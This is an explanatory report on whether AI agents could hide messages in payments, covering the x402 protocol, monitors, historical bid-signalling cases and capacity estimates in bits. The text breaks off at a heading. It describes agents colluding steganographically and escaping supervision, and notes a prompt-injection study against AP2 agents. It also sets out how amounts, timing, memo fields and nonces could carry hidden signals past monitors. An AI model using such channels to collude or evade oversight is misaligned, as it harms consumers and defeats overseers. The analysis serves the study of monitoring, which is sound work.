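# Economic transactions as covert communication channels between AI systems

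## How AI agents pay and who can see the payments

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as web search, code or a payment account. Agents have begun to buy data, computing power and services from one another, and each purchase leaves a record. Suppose two companies each run a purchasing agent. The agents compete for the same supplies and sometimes buy from each other, and both companies log every payment with its amount, its time and perhaps a line of text. If one agent has some control over those details and the other can read them, the two could in principle share information, such as the price each means to bid, while the log looks like ordinary trade. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The question is whether AI agents could use payments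 this way, and whether anyone watching would notice.

*AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) describes how developers put money into an AI agent's wallet and let the agent pay for services as it works, with nobody approving each purchase. An agent payment is a payment that an AI agent decides on and sends without such approval. The agent's deployer is the person or organisation that runs it and on whose behalf it acts. The money is usually USDC, a stablecoin, which is a digital token that the company Circle issues and pegs to the dollar. It moves on blockchains, which are ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. Anyone can read the blockchains that matter here. Much of the evidence comes from Base, a blockchain that the American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase built.

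### One payment, step by step

Most of what researchers know about agent payments comes from a single protocol, x402. Coinbase introduced it in May 2025. In July 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that a new x402 Foundation had taken it over, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard, Google and Stripe. The name comes from HTTP, the protocol that browsers and web servers use to talk to each other. HTTP has a list of numbered replies, such as 404 for "not found", and number 402, "Payment Required", had sat almost unused for decades. x402 turns it into a working payment step:

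1. The agent's software asks a seller's server for something, say a page of market data.
2. The server replies with code 402 and its terms: the amount, the token, the blockchain, the seller's wallet address and a deadline. In the worked example in *x402 Specification v2*, the price is one cent in USDC and the buyer has 60 seconds.
3. The agent's software writes a payment order with six items: the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, the time from which the order is valid, the time at which it expires, and a random number (a "nonce") that stops anyone from using the order twice. It signs the order with the wallet's private key and repeats its request with the order attached.
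4. The server hands the order to a facilitator, the service that checks and settles a payment between two agents. The facilitator confirms that the signature is genuine, that the wallet holds enough money and that the order matches the quoted terms.
5. The facilitator submits the order to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The USDC moves from the buyer's wallet to the seller's, and the server delivers the data.

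The facilitator never holds the money, as Cloudflare's developer documentation points out. It only passes on an order that the buyer has already signed.

This sequence determines who controls which detail. The seller sets the price, so a buyer that pays the quoted amount controls only what it buys and when. On Base, the buyer can also pay more than the price, because the facilitator accepts any amount that meets or exceeds it, but on Solana, another blockchain, the amount must match exactly. Sellers have more freedom because they can quote different prices to different buyers, and the specification mentions discounts for verified users. The facilitator cannot change the amount or the payee, because the signature covers both, but it has some influence over when a payment reaches the ledger, which depends partly on how quickly it acts.

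Coinbase's documentation also describes variable-price payments, in which the buyer authorises a maximum and the seller takes only what the job cost, and batches of payments that settle later. If a batch settles as a single transfer, the ledger shows one entry for many purchases, which gives outside observers less information. Few sellers have adopted the authorised maximum so far. In June 2026, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 259 listings that offered it, and 185 of those came from a single address that had never settled a payment on Base.

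### What a payment exposes

On Base, settlement records the whole signed order on the public ledger. The text that accompanies a payment is sent separately and never appears on the ledger.

| Item | Who sets it | Who can see it, besides the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Seller quotes it, buyer signs it | Anyone |
| Time of settlement | Buyer, then facilitator | Anyone |
| Payer and payee addresses | Each side's choice of wallet | Anyone |
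| Validity times and nonce | Buyer's software | Anyone |
| Resource URL | Seller, with details the buyer fills in | Seller's server and facilitator |
| Description | Seller | Seller's server and facilitator |
| Reason | Buyer, if its software has the field | Seller's server and facilitator |

The last three rows are based on *Hardening x402* (Stantchev 2026), a paper about personal data leaking through payments. The resource URL is the web address of what the agent is buying, the description is a human-readable label for it, and the reason is a note from the buyer's side. All three are sent in plain text to the seller's server and then to the facilitator before any money moves, and Stantchev notes that the protocol sets no limits on their content. Free-text parts of a payment like these are called memo fields.

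The current specification gives buyers less room to add text than Stantchev's account suggests. The core of version 2 has a URL, a description and a file type, all of which appear in the seller's terms, but no reason field. Particular client software therefore probably adds the reason string, and many agent payments won't have one. Buyers can still put text in the web addresses that their software composes and requests, and Stantchev says these addresses regularly contain names, email addresses or session tokens. The specification also lets buyers append information to "extensions", optional add-ons that a seller can offer.

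The ledger also has large gaps. It records wallet addresses but no names, and Ling and colleagues stress that nothing on it shows who controls a payment. It also omits the web request that prompted the payment and any sign of whether an AI was involved. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, points out that a scheduled script and an agent produce the same record. In the example of the two purchasing agents, someone reading this entry would learn that one address paid another a cent at two minutes past ten, but not that the addresses belong to rival companies or what the cent bought.

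### Card payments and signed mandates

Agents can also pay by card or bank transfer. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, supports both, as well as stablecoins. It is meant to prove that a person authorised a purchase. Valentin's *The Agent Economy*, a post for the software company Splunk, explains that AP2 represents each purchase with three signed records, or "mandates". The Intent Mandate sets out what the user wants, including constraints and a spending cap. The Cart Mandate lists exactly what the agent assembled, from which seller and at what price. The Payment Mandate specifies the charge and how to make it. Users approve the cart in real time if they are present, and otherwise rely on the Intent Mandate to authorise the agent in advance. Only purchases authorised in advance are agent payments in the sense used here.

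Unlike x402 payments, card payments don't appear on a public ledger, so outsiders can't see them. But banks and card networks know who their customers are, and anyone with access to the mandates can compare the user's signed statement of what they wanted with what the agent bought. This comparison is limited because the signatures show that an agent had permission to buy, but little about why it chose one seller or price over another. Valentin describes a security study of AP2 in which attackers planted instructions in the material an agent read and succeeded every time in manipulating how it ranked products, while the signatures remained valid.

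The two approaches may well merge, since the Linux Foundation says x402 will support cards as well as stablecoins. The figures below all come from x402 because it is currently the only one outsiders can measure.

### How much agents pay

Merit Systems, which runs the x402 index x402scan, reports on its page *x402* that the protocol had carried 200.2 million payments worth $52.9 million by 8 August 2026, from 849,300 buyers to 262,500 sellers. Hodge gives almost the same totals for the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains, with 198.9 million payments worth $52.7 million since May 2025. The average payment is about 26 cents in both counts.

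A typical payment is much smaller than that, because a few large transfers pull the average up. Grigera Naón, reporting on a study by the analytics firm Chainalysis, puts more than 87% of x402 payments on Base below 10 cents. The median on Base in August 2026 was six tenths of a cent, according to Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026). (The $2.6 billion in that title covers every payment that uses the same kind of signed order, and nearly nine tenths of it went through one contract that moves money between blockchains and has nothing to do with agents.)

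It is much harder to say how many of these payments come from AI agents buying something they need. Ling and colleagues examined 136.7 million payments on Base, worth $44.1 million, from September 2025 to June 2026. They traced the money into and out of each wallet, then grouped wallets that appeared to be linked. By their test, about 21% of the payments were fictitious, meaning that a wallet paid itself or the money circulated inside a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a linked group, leaving 15% that might be trade between independent parties. Inflating the count costs little because facilitators cover the network fees, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 for the entire set.

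Hodge tried to isolate payments made by AI agents. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million, of which between 0.6% and 7.5% looked like the work of agents. The range depends heavily on the assumption that an agent pays varying amounts while a script repeats the same price. Hodge concedes that this may miss agents that do a single job. Bitquery's data suggest that a script's payments can also vary. One wallet on Base sent 13.2 million payments to a single address over 52 days, about three every second, at 183,820 different prices. This traffic looks mechanical. Nobody has shown that an AI was behind it, and nothing suggests that it carried a hidden message.

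So the headline figures are a poor guide to how much AI agents trade with each other today. I put more weight on Hodge's estimate that agents move roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month over x402.

### Who can watch

A monitor is whoever watches the agents for hidden coordination. Five kinds come up in practice, and they differ mainly in what they can access. Besides payments, a monitor might read the messages agents exchange, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, or the model's internals (the numerical activity inside the network while it runs). In the table, a platform is a marketplace where agents trade or a service that hosts them.

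| Monitor | Payments | Messages | Reasoning | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Its own agents', with text fields | Its own agents' | Usually, if the model's provider supplies it | Only if it runs the model itself |
| Platform | Those that pass through it | Those that pass through it | Only if it hosts the agents | Only if it hosts the models |
| Facilitator | Those it settles, with text fields | No | No | No |
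| Regulator | Public ledger; other records by legal demand | By legal demand, if someone kept them | By legal demand, if someone kept it | Rarely, with the developer's help |
| Outside auditor | Public ledger only | No | No | No |

The deployer can see the most because it can read its own agent's reasoning, but if the two purchasing agents belong to different companies, neither company can read the reasoning of the other's agent. Deployers also have to keep records. Stantchev's software logs every payment decision with a time, an agent identifier and a cryptographic link to the previous entry, so that later tampering can be detected. The x402 documentation lists an optional extension for signed offers and receipts, which could also serve as records.

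Facilitators see less of each agent's activity but handle payments from far more agents. Bitquery found that twenty wallets relayed nine out of ten payments on Base in August 2026, and that all twenty drew their funds from the same source, which suggests a single operator. Such an operator could compare payments, including their text fields, across thousands of unrelated deployers. However, according to Circle's documentation, a seller's server can verify payments directly, and if the seller also handles its own settlement, no outside facilitator sees the payments.

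Existing financial controls don't suit any of these monitors. Hodge notes that agent payments fall below nearly every threshold for value and exceed nearly every threshold for number, so controls designed around human spending miss them. A person also has no time to review a payment between signature and settlement.

For outside auditors, a more basic difficulty is working out who is paying whom. Wallets funded from the same source often belong to one operator, so investigators use shared funding as a clue to ownership. Ling and colleagues warn that this clue is unreliable for agents, because companies that manage wallets routinely fund many customers' agents from one account. On the ledger, a hundred unrelated customers of such a company can look just like one firm with a hundred wallets. An auditor who suspects that two wallets are being used to coordinate would first have to establish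 that they belong to different owners.

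## What makes a payment a hidden message

An auditor who knows who owns two wallets still has to decide what would count as a hidden message between them. Payments always reveal something. A company that suddenly buys ten times its usual computing power is probably busy, and its rivals may draw conclusions even though nobody sent them a message. Computer scientists who faced a similar problem in the early 1970s used a bill as one of their examples.

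### Covert and subliminal channels

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data, for example to calculate a company's taxes. The program has to read the data to do its job, but it might also pass the data to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer no evidence. Lampson listed several ways the data could get out. The program could write to a file that its owner can read. It could open and close a file in a pattern, since other programs can tell whether a file is in use. It could also vary how hard it works, which changes the machine's speed for other programs, including one that the owner is running at the same time.

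The program could also encode data in the bill for its services, since the owner must get a copy. Lampson thought that a standard form would cut this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, but that closing it completely would take much more. He proposed letting the customer determine the bill. He admitted that this sounds absurd, but noted that industrial purchase orders already work this way. The vendor publishes its terms, the customer calculates what it owes, and the vendor can turn the job down. Because the bill follows from published terms, the program can't choose what goes in it and so can't use it to send data.

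Lampson used "covert channel" only for things not intended to transfer information at all, such as the machine's changing speed. He called the bill a "legitimate" channel because bills are meant to convey information. Researchers have since redrawn these boundaries more than once. For payments, the simplest definition counts both kinds of channel as covert, as long as the monitor does not notice them. A bill is meant to tell the owner what the customer owes, so a program that uses it to report the customer's data is using it as a covert channel.

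The carrier is the feature of a payment that holds the hidden information. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that the receiver can read later, such as the amount or the text in a memo field. In a timing channel, the sender changes when something happens, such as the gap between two payments. The two types overlap for payments because a ledger also stores the time of each one.

The other founding example comes from Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories. He imagined two accomplices in separate prison cells who can communicate only through messages that the warden's staff carry. The warden reads every message and passes on only those that look innocent. To plan an escape, the prisoners have to hide the plan in messages that the warden can read in full.

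Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explains that he first thought of the hidden channel as a way to cheat in systems for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The host to such a system wanted to decode every transmission and confirm that it contained only the agreed data. In Simmons's simplest case, two ciphers decode to the same approved message. The host decodes whichever one arrives and finds the approved message, which itself conceals nothing. But the receiver also notes which cipher the sender used, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this channel "subliminal" because it operates in the open, yet the host cannot detect it.

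A payment can carry a hidden message when more than one price is acceptable. If a seller's agent may quote either 50 or 51 cents for the same report, its choice could encode one bit. Hiding the existence of a message in this way is called steganography.

### Four conditions

These examples suggest a definition. A payment carries a hidden message if four conditions hold:

1. The sender has a free choice. At least two versions of the payment would pass as normal business, and the sender picks one.
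2. A shared code exists. This is a convention, known to sender and receiver but not to the monitor, that maps features of payments to meanings.
3. The receiver acts on it. It does something, such as bidding lower, that it would not have done if the payment had looked different.
4. The monitor does not notice. As far as the monitor can tell, the payment fits the honest pattern, which is the probability distribution of payments when no one is hiding a message.

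A payment can carry a hidden message even if neither agent intends anything in the way a person does. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute study for the Australian government, likewise uses words such as "colluding" for patterns of behaviour and their effects, without implying human-like intent. Two agents could therefore settle into a shared code over many trades without ever describing it in their reasoning. The test is whether the receiver's behaviour depends on the coded feature.

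The third condition exists partly because large sets of numbers contain many accidental patterns. Someone who searches a million payments for amounts that spell out a word or match a product code will find some. Such a coincidence is only interesting if another agent responds to it.

The fourth condition always refers to a particular monitor. An auditor who has only the public ledger can't see a text field that the facilitator can read, so a payment may be hidden from the auditor even if its message is obvious to the facilitator. Whether a payment is hidden also depends on what the monitor is looking for. A bank that checks payments for fraud may process coded amounts every day without noticing the code.

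### What falls outside the definition

A side channel is an unintended leak. The busy company that bought more computing power revealed something to its rivals, but it did not choose the amount in order to tell them, and no code existed. Simmons called his own invention a "side" channel, but most security researchers now keep that term for leaks without a willing sender. Monitors have to treat side channels and covert channels differently, because the company that owns a leaking agent would normally want to stop the leak, while the sender in a covert channel wants to keep it open.

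Encryption hides what a message means, but not that someone sent it. An agent that put a long string of scrambled characters in a memo field would keep the message secret but attract attention. In the prison story this would be a poor strategy, because the warden refuses to carry anything he can't read.

Economists also distinguish cheap talk from costly signals, based on whether sending the message itself gives the receiver a reason to believe it. Cheap talk is communication that commits the sender to little or nothing. A costly signal is an action whose expense makes it credible, such as a long warranty that only the maker of a reliable product could afford to offer. A hidden message can be either. An extra tenth of a cent on a payment costs almost nothing, so what it conveys is close to cheap talk, and the receiver needs another reason to trust it.

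Ordinary price moves are harder to exclude. Suppose one petrol station raises its price, hoping that the station across the road will follow, and it does. The first had a free choice, the second understood and acted, and no words passed between them. Baker (1996), a former director of the US Federal Trade Commission's Bureau of Economics, pointed out in a speech on electronic price fixing that a judge could easily describe this as an offer and an acceptance. American courts nevertheless don't treat it as an illegal agreement. One reason is that a court can order firms to stop negotiating, but if they only watched each other's prices, the court would have to set the prices itself.

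The petrol station's price also fails the second condition, because it needs no code to show that petrol now costs more. One test is whether the message would survive if the sender replaced the feature carrying it with another that had the same commercial effect. For example, if a seller rounds a price from $67,444 to $67,000, the buyer gets the same thing for nearly the same money, so any meaning lost with the last three digits was not part of the trade.

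### Three kinds of collusion

Agents might use hidden messages for several purposes. One could leak its own deployer's confidential data, which was Lampson's concern, or two could coordinate to escape supervision. The purpose that researchers discuss most for markets is collusion. Reid and colleagues define algorithmic collusion as agents discovering, while they run, a way of coordinating that helps each with its own goal but that the rules they share prohibit. They divide it into three kinds:

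- In explicit collusion, the agents openly discuss their strategy. A monitor that reads their messages has the best chance of catching this kind.
- In tacit collusion, each agent adapts to what it sees the others do, and prices end up above the competitive level with no agreement and no message. The petrol stations are an example.
- In steganographic collusion, the agents communicate through channels that evade detection. The signal may lie in their choice of words or topics, or in their actions, including the amounts and timing of their bids.

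Collusion through messages hidden in payments is steganographic. In Baker's account, the law separates tacit collusion from other kinds because it prohibits a process of negotiation and exchange of assurances, not high prices as such. That prohibition also covers negotiation in code. But steganographic collusion can look just like tacit collusion to a monitor, because in both cases the log shows agents trading at high prices and no conversation about prices. Reid and colleagues warn that this defeats any monitoring that relies on observing an exchange.

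They also point out that the organisation running the agents usually gains from collusion, while consumers pay for it. This matters for the fourth condition because deployers have the best view of their own agents but little reason to ask why one has become more profitable.

### When people did it

People have been hiding messages in commercial data for decades, and a few cases are well documented. Of the cases described here, only the airline fares plausibly met all four conditions, and only for a few years.

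Around the end of the 1980s, the leading U.S. airlines sent their fares, including proposed fares that had not yet taken effect, to a joint venture called the Airline Tariff Publishing Company. It passed the fares to the reservation systems that travel agents used and gave the airlines detailed reports that outsiders in practice could not get. According to Baker, who worked on the government's side of the case, an airline would propose a change on one route and attach a footnote code that linked it to a second route. Rivals would respond by copying the proposal or changing part of it, sometimes adding routes, until all of them had posted a consistent set. The linked routes typically had nothing in common in cost or demand. Baker thinks the most attractive deals were probably those in which two airlines each raised fares into the other's hub.

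The government argued that this was too complicated to result from airlines simply following each other's prices, and said it could identify about fifty separate agreements. It also doubted the airlines' innocent explanations, such as the claim that the "last ticket date" on a fare helped travellers to buy before the price changed. Those dates were wrong about half the time and did not bind the airlines. Most of the exchanges were cheap talk, since few customers could buy the fares before the airlines reached a consensus.

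The airlines could choose footnote codes freely, shared an understanding of what they meant, and acted on what they read. Travellers and travel agents had little chance of noticing. Antitrust enforcers learned to read the codes only after the practice had gone on for several years. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, records that the Justice Department sued eight airlines and the publishing company in December 1992, and that prices fell in response to the investigation. The airlines settled and accepted limits on how they could use the shared database, so no court tested the government's reading of the codes. Baker's account in effect presents the government's side.

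The best data come from an auction of radio licences that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, held from August 1996 to January 1997. It offered 1,479 licences for mobile phone services in 493 numbered markets. After each round of bidding, the FCC published every bid with its bidder, amount and time. Bids were in whole dollars and often ran into the millions, so bidders could choose the last three digits at almost no cost, and some used them to spell out market numbers.

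*United States v. Omnipoint Corp* (1998), a set of court filings from the US Department of Justice, describes one exchange. Omnipoint and NextWave both wanted the licence for Toledo, market 444. NextWave also wanted the licences for Salisbury and Lancaster.

| Round | What the two companies did |
|---|---|
| 167 | NextWave took the lead in Salisbury with a bid of $51,000 |
| 168 and 169 | Omnipoint bid $1,251,015 for Toledo, and NextWave topped it with $1,377,001 |
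| 170 | Omnipoint retook Toledo at $1,515,002. It also bid $67,444 for Salisbury and $513,444 for Lancaster, then withdrew both of those bids |
| 171 | Omnipoint came back with lower bids of $66,444 for Salisbury and $512,444 for Lancaster, but NextWave beat them with $68,000 and $514,000 |
| 172 onwards | Nobody bid for any of the three licences again |

The Department of Justice read the two sets of 444s as an offer by Omnipoint to leave Salisbury and Lancaster alone if NextWave gave up Toledo. NextWave stopped bidding for Toledo even though, according to the department, it was willing to pay more than Omnipoint's final price. The exchange included a free choice, a code and a response.

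The signals were not well hidden, since the market numbers and every bid were public. The scheme came to light in November 1996, when High Plains complained about a rival bidder, Mercury. RCR Wireless, a trade newspaper, reported that Mercury's bids had ended in the market numbers for Lubbock (264) or Amarillo (013), and High Plains took them as a warning to stay out of Lubbock. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order on Reconsideration* (1997), the regulator told all bidders about the complaint on 20 December and asked them to review its rule against collusion, and Mercury's signalling stopped. Mercury freely admitted using the digits. It told the regulator that they were nothing more than "gamesmanship", according to RCR Wireless' *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case*. The FCC proposed the $650,000 fine but let Mercury have its licences, partly because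 the company had been so open.

In November 1998 the Department of Justice sued Omnipoint, Mercury and a third bidder. The cases ended in settlements that barred the bidders from including digits that identify licences in future bids, and Omnipoint admitted nothing. High Plains had a good reason to report the signals because they threatened it, but a receiver that profits from an arrangement has no such reason to report it.

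Cramton and Schwartz (1999), who had advised the Department of Justice on the case, tried to measure how common the practice was in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*. They wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for retaliation, in which a company punishes a rival for competing elsewhere by bidding in a market it does not itself want. The program flagged 559 bids from round 40 on. After checking these by hand and looking separately for market numbers in the bids, they counted 37 bouts of retaliation, 23 with coded digits and 14 without.

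Many bids with suspicious final digits turned out to be innocent. More than 1,500 bids ended in 1, probably because bidders hoped to beat a rival by a dollar. The company NorthCoast ended many of its bids with 011 as a kind of signature. Other endings were apparently signals. When USWest bid $313,378 for a licence in Waterloo, Iowa, the 378 was the market number of Rochester, Minnesota, where it wanted a rival to stop bidding. Market numbers ran from 1 to 493, so NorthCoast's 011 could also have stood for a market, and an observer could not have told from the digits alone which bids were signals.

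Six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, and together they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences, they paid $2.50 per person covered, while the other bidders paid $4.34. But the licences they won by signalling were not noticeably cheaper than similar ones. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that bidders signalled most where competition was fiercest, and that the threat of retaliation kept prices down elsewhere. They stress that their evidence is circumstantial and that some apparent signals may be coincidences.

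Cramton and Schwartz found that retaliation with coded digits won the disputed licence in 12 of 23 bouts, and retaliation without them in 7 of 14, so both worked about half the time. The code may therefore have added little to what a rival could already work out from the bids, though the samples are small and the uncoded bouts include only those clear enough for an outsider to recognise. Cramton and Schwartz class all of this signalling as tacit collusion, while the government called the same conduct an illegal agreement.

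A 1999 German spectrum auction shows how little prior arrangement a signal may need. The phone company Mannesmann opened by bidding 18.18 million marks per megahertz on five blocks of spectrum and 20 million on the other five. Each new bid had to exceed the last by at least 10%, so the lowest bid that could beat 18.18 million was almost exactly 20 million. Its main rival, T-Mobil, bid 20 million on the cheaper five blocks and left the rest alone, and the auction closed after two rounds with each company holding half. The companies didn't need to agree on a code, because anyone who knew the 10% rule could work out the suggested split. That included the auctioneer, so the bid fails the secrecy conditions.

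In 2020, Commonwealth Bank of Australia found that people were sending tiny payments, often to former partners, to put threats in the description line. The bank later began to block such payments. These messages don't meet the definition because they were in plain English, not code, and the victims could read them. But they still passed through a large bank's systems before anyone there checked for them.

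### The worry as an argument

AI agents differ from these companies in some obvious ways. They can make thousands of payments in the time it takes an auction to complete a round, and nobody reviews each one. On the other hand, the airlines had dealt with each other for years, and the licence bidders had a public list of market numbers to refer to. Two agents from different companies may share nothing like that. The concern that agents could use payments to coordinate in secret rests on five premises:

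1. Agent payments leave enough free choice to carry a useful message.
2. Coded payments can look honest, meaning that a monitor who compares them with normal trade would see nothing unusual.
3. Agents can arrive at a shared code, whether by design or through experience, and act on it.
4. The code gains them something that they could not get by watching each other's prices.
5. Monitors cannot detect the channel, or shrink it, at a cost that the people who run and use payment systems would bear.

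The first three premises together make hidden messages possible. The fourth gives agents a motive to send them, at least where the aim is to raise prices. If it is false, agents may still overcharge their customers, but an investigator who searches their payments for codes will be looking for the wrong thing. The fourth premise matters less for an agent that leaks data, since prices alone would rarely convey a customer list. The fifth determines whether the problem lasts. Lampson expected that some leaks would be too expensive to close, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate a small leak should instead limit how much information gets through.

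## How much amounts, timing and memo fields can carry

Limiting a leak, as Lampson suggested, requires a way to measure it. The usual unit is the bit. If a sender can choose among N options that the receiver can tell apart, one choice carries at most

log₂ N bits

which is the number of times one has to halve N to get down to a single option. Two possible prices give 1 bit, four give 2, and 1,000 give almost 10. This is a ceiling. To reach it, the sender must be free to use every option equally often, the receiver must read each one without error, and the two must have a shared code. Because of the logarithm, halving the number of options removes only one bit.

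We can use this formula to test the first premise of the worry, that agent payments leave enough free choice to carry a useful message.

### Amounts

USDC has six decimal places, so its smallest unit is a millionth of a dollar. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the x402 format with a sample payment of 1000 units, or a tenth of a cent. A payment of 30 cents, close to the average on Base in Ling and colleagues' data, is 300,000 units. If an agent can vary that amount within a tenth of a cent, it can choose among 1,000 values and send just under 10 bits. The spectrum bidders also had 1,000 values in the last three digits of their bids, and they needed a little under 9 bits to name one of 493 markets.

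Most agent payments are much smaller than 30 cents. The median is six tenths of a cent, and varying it by the same proportion allows only 20 values, or 4.3 bits. Many prices also hardly vary. Ling and colleagues found that 93% of x402 payments on Solana used one of five amounts. An agent that used only those amounts could send at most 2.3 bits per payment.

The seller usually controls these bits because it sets the price, and a buyer can use them only by overpaying. Base allows overpayment, and Solana may now allow it too. The documentation for r402, a software library for x402 payments, describes a Solana rule that rejects only underpayment. Facilitators may also enforce the rules less strictly than they are written, since Wang and colleagues tested 15 facilitators and found that every one broke at least one of eight basic security rules.

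Variable-price payments let the seller encode more information. A seller that could claim any amount up to one cent would have 10,000 values to choose from, or 13.3 bits per payment. The seller would have far fewer values to choose from if the buyer measured its own usage.

### Timing

The x402 examples give a buyer 60 seconds to pay. Suppose settlement adds an unpredictable delay of up to two seconds. A receiver watching the ledger then can't reliably distinguish payments sent less than two seconds apart, so the window has about 30 usable slots and carries at most 4.9 bits.

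The two seconds are an assumption, and the real figure depends on the blockchain and the facilitator. Stellar, another blockchain that supports x402, advertises settlement in under five seconds. If all five seconds were unpredictable, the window would have 12 slots and carry 3.6 bits. But a seller sees the buyer's request arrive at its server before settlement begins. If that arrival time were accurate to a tenth of a second, the same window would have 600 slots and carry 9.2 bits.

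The buyer's software writes the validity times in a payment order as exact numbers of seconds, and settlement delays don't affect them. An expiry time that could plausibly fall on any of 60 seconds would carry up to 5.9 bits.

### Memo fields and other data

Text can carry much more. Solana's *Payment with memo* describes a field of up to 256 characters, intended for things like order numbers and customer references. If each character could be any of 64 letters, digits and symbols, the field would hold 1,536 bits, but the result would look like gibberish.

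A memo that has to read as normal English holds less, because readers can often guess the next letter from the ones before it. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated that English contains about one bit of information per character, and *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports a similar figure from measurements with a language model. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026), which counts only letters and spaces, estimates 0.74 bits per character for prose by OpenAI's GPT-5 and 0.77 for human prose. These figures measure the text's unpredictability, or entropy. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) explains that a message hidden in text that is statistically identical to a model's normal output can't contain more bits, on average, than that output's entropy. A full memo in ordinary English could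 therefore hide roughly 190 to 260 bits, about twenty times as many as the amount of a 30-cent payment can hide.

But memos are also the easiest carrier to read. A person or a language model can judge whether the text makes sense, and a deployer can check an order number against its own records. Neither check works for the last digits of a freely chosen price. The receiver also has to be able to see the memo. Solana's platform stores it in its own records rather than on the blockchain, but r402 accepts payments with a memo on the Solana blockchain itself, where anyone can read it.

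The largest field on the public ledger is the random number that prevents anyone from using a payment order twice. It is 32 bytes (256 bits) long on Base, and studies of hidden messages in blockchains have used similar fields. An agent's wallet software normally generates this number, so the language model doesn't choose it. An agent could hide a message in it only if it could change that software or write its own, which is realistic for agents that write code. The lower figures for amounts and timing therefore assume that the agent pays through software it can't alter.

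### Choices that remain when the amount is fixed

Fixing prices and removing text would not close the channel. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposed operating system for AI agents, blocks agents from sending raw data to the outside world. Its designers still list several ways to leak information, including the timing of a request, the length of an output, the order of its contents and the choice of whether to make a request at all. They aim to shrink these channels because they don't think anyone can eliminate them. Agents that make payments have similar choices:

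| Choice | Example | Options | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to pay | Eight sellers offer the same data at the same price | 8 | 3 bits |
| Whether to pay | The agent buys or skips a purchase in a given hour | 2 | 1 bit |
| How to split a bill | The agent pays 30 cents in two parts, each in whole cents | 29 | 4.9 bits |
| In what order to pay | The agent makes five different purchases | 120 | 6.9 bits |

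Anyone can read a public ledger, so an agent could signal to a rival without paying it, by choosing which third party to buy from, as long as the rival knows the agent's wallet address. But the agent may not yet have eight interchangeable sellers to choose from. Ling and colleagues found that the 25,163 listings for Base in Coinbase's catalogue led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10 or more.

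When choices are independent, the numbers of options multiply and the bits add. An agent that controls both the amount and the timing of a 30-cent payment can choose among 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 combinations, or 14.9 bits.

### Noise, speed and cost

Real channels fall short of these ceilings. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, set out the general formula for capacity in bits per unit of time:

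C = max [H(X) − H(X|Y)] / E(T)

X is what the sender does and Y is what the receiver sees. H(X) is the entropy of the sender's choice, which equals log₂ N if all N options are equally likely and is lower otherwise. H(X|Y) is the receiver's remaining uncertainty about X after seeing Y, so H(X) − H(X|Y) is the information that gets through. E(T) is the average time each signal takes. The maximum is taken over how often the sender uses each option. Noise raises H(X|Y) and slower signals raise E(T), both of which lower the capacity.

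Failed payments are one source of noise. Suppose an agent sends one bit an hour by making or skipping a purchase, and one payment in ten fails for unrelated reasons. A payment that arrives is unambiguous, but a missing one might be a signal or a fault. This ambiguity cuts the capacity from 1 bit an hour to about 0.76, or to 0.32 if half of all payments fail. Moskowitz and Kang analysed the same kind of channel in a shared database, where one user signals by rejecting an update but other users may reject it too. Making rejections more common weakened the signal but also made honest users wait longer for their updates. Payments do fail in practice. Wang and colleagues examined 119 million x402 transactions and found that facilitators had spent about $5,800 in network fees on failed ones.

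Noise affects amounts much less because the ledger records every digit. Noise arises mainly when something else changes the price after the agent has chosen it. If a seller's discount software moved the price unpredictably within a range of a hundredth of a cent, only about ten of the 1,000 values would remain distinguishable, enough to carry 3.3 bits.

Speed matters most for timing signals. A 60-second window with 30 slots carries 4.9 bits per payment but 0.08 bits per second, while a six-second window with three slots carries 1.6 bits per payment but 0.26 bits per second. A sender in a hurry would do better with many payments in short windows, and one that pays a fee each time would do better with fewer payments in long windows.

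According to Coinbase's *CDP Facilitator*, the company processes 1,000 blockchain transactions a month for free, then charges the seller a tenth of a cent for each additional one. If a payment carries 10 bits, that fee is a hundredth of a cent per bit, or less if Coinbase settles many payments in one batch.

The other costs of sending a bit depend on whether the agent would have made the payment anyway. A buyer that overpays by a random amount of up to a tenth of a cent loses a twentieth of a cent on average. If each overpayment carries about 10 bits, one cent buys about 200 bits. A buyer that makes an unnecessary 30-cent purchase to send 10 bits pays 3 cents per bit. But if the sender and receiver are cooperating, the receiver can return the money. Ling and colleagues traced one operator that made 31.6 million payments into its own hub and sent 98% of the money back to the wallet that had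 funded them, at a net cost of $6,917. This shows how cheaply linked wallets can generate traffic, though nothing suggests that those payments contained messages.

Even a tiny fee may discourage this. Coinbase began charging on 1 January 2026, and x402 payments on Base then had their largest sustained fall. However, several large operators shut down within days of the fee's introduction, and Ling and colleagues could not separate the two effects.

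A sender that also wants its payments to look honest has to send information at a lower rate, as *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) points out.

### A standard from 1985

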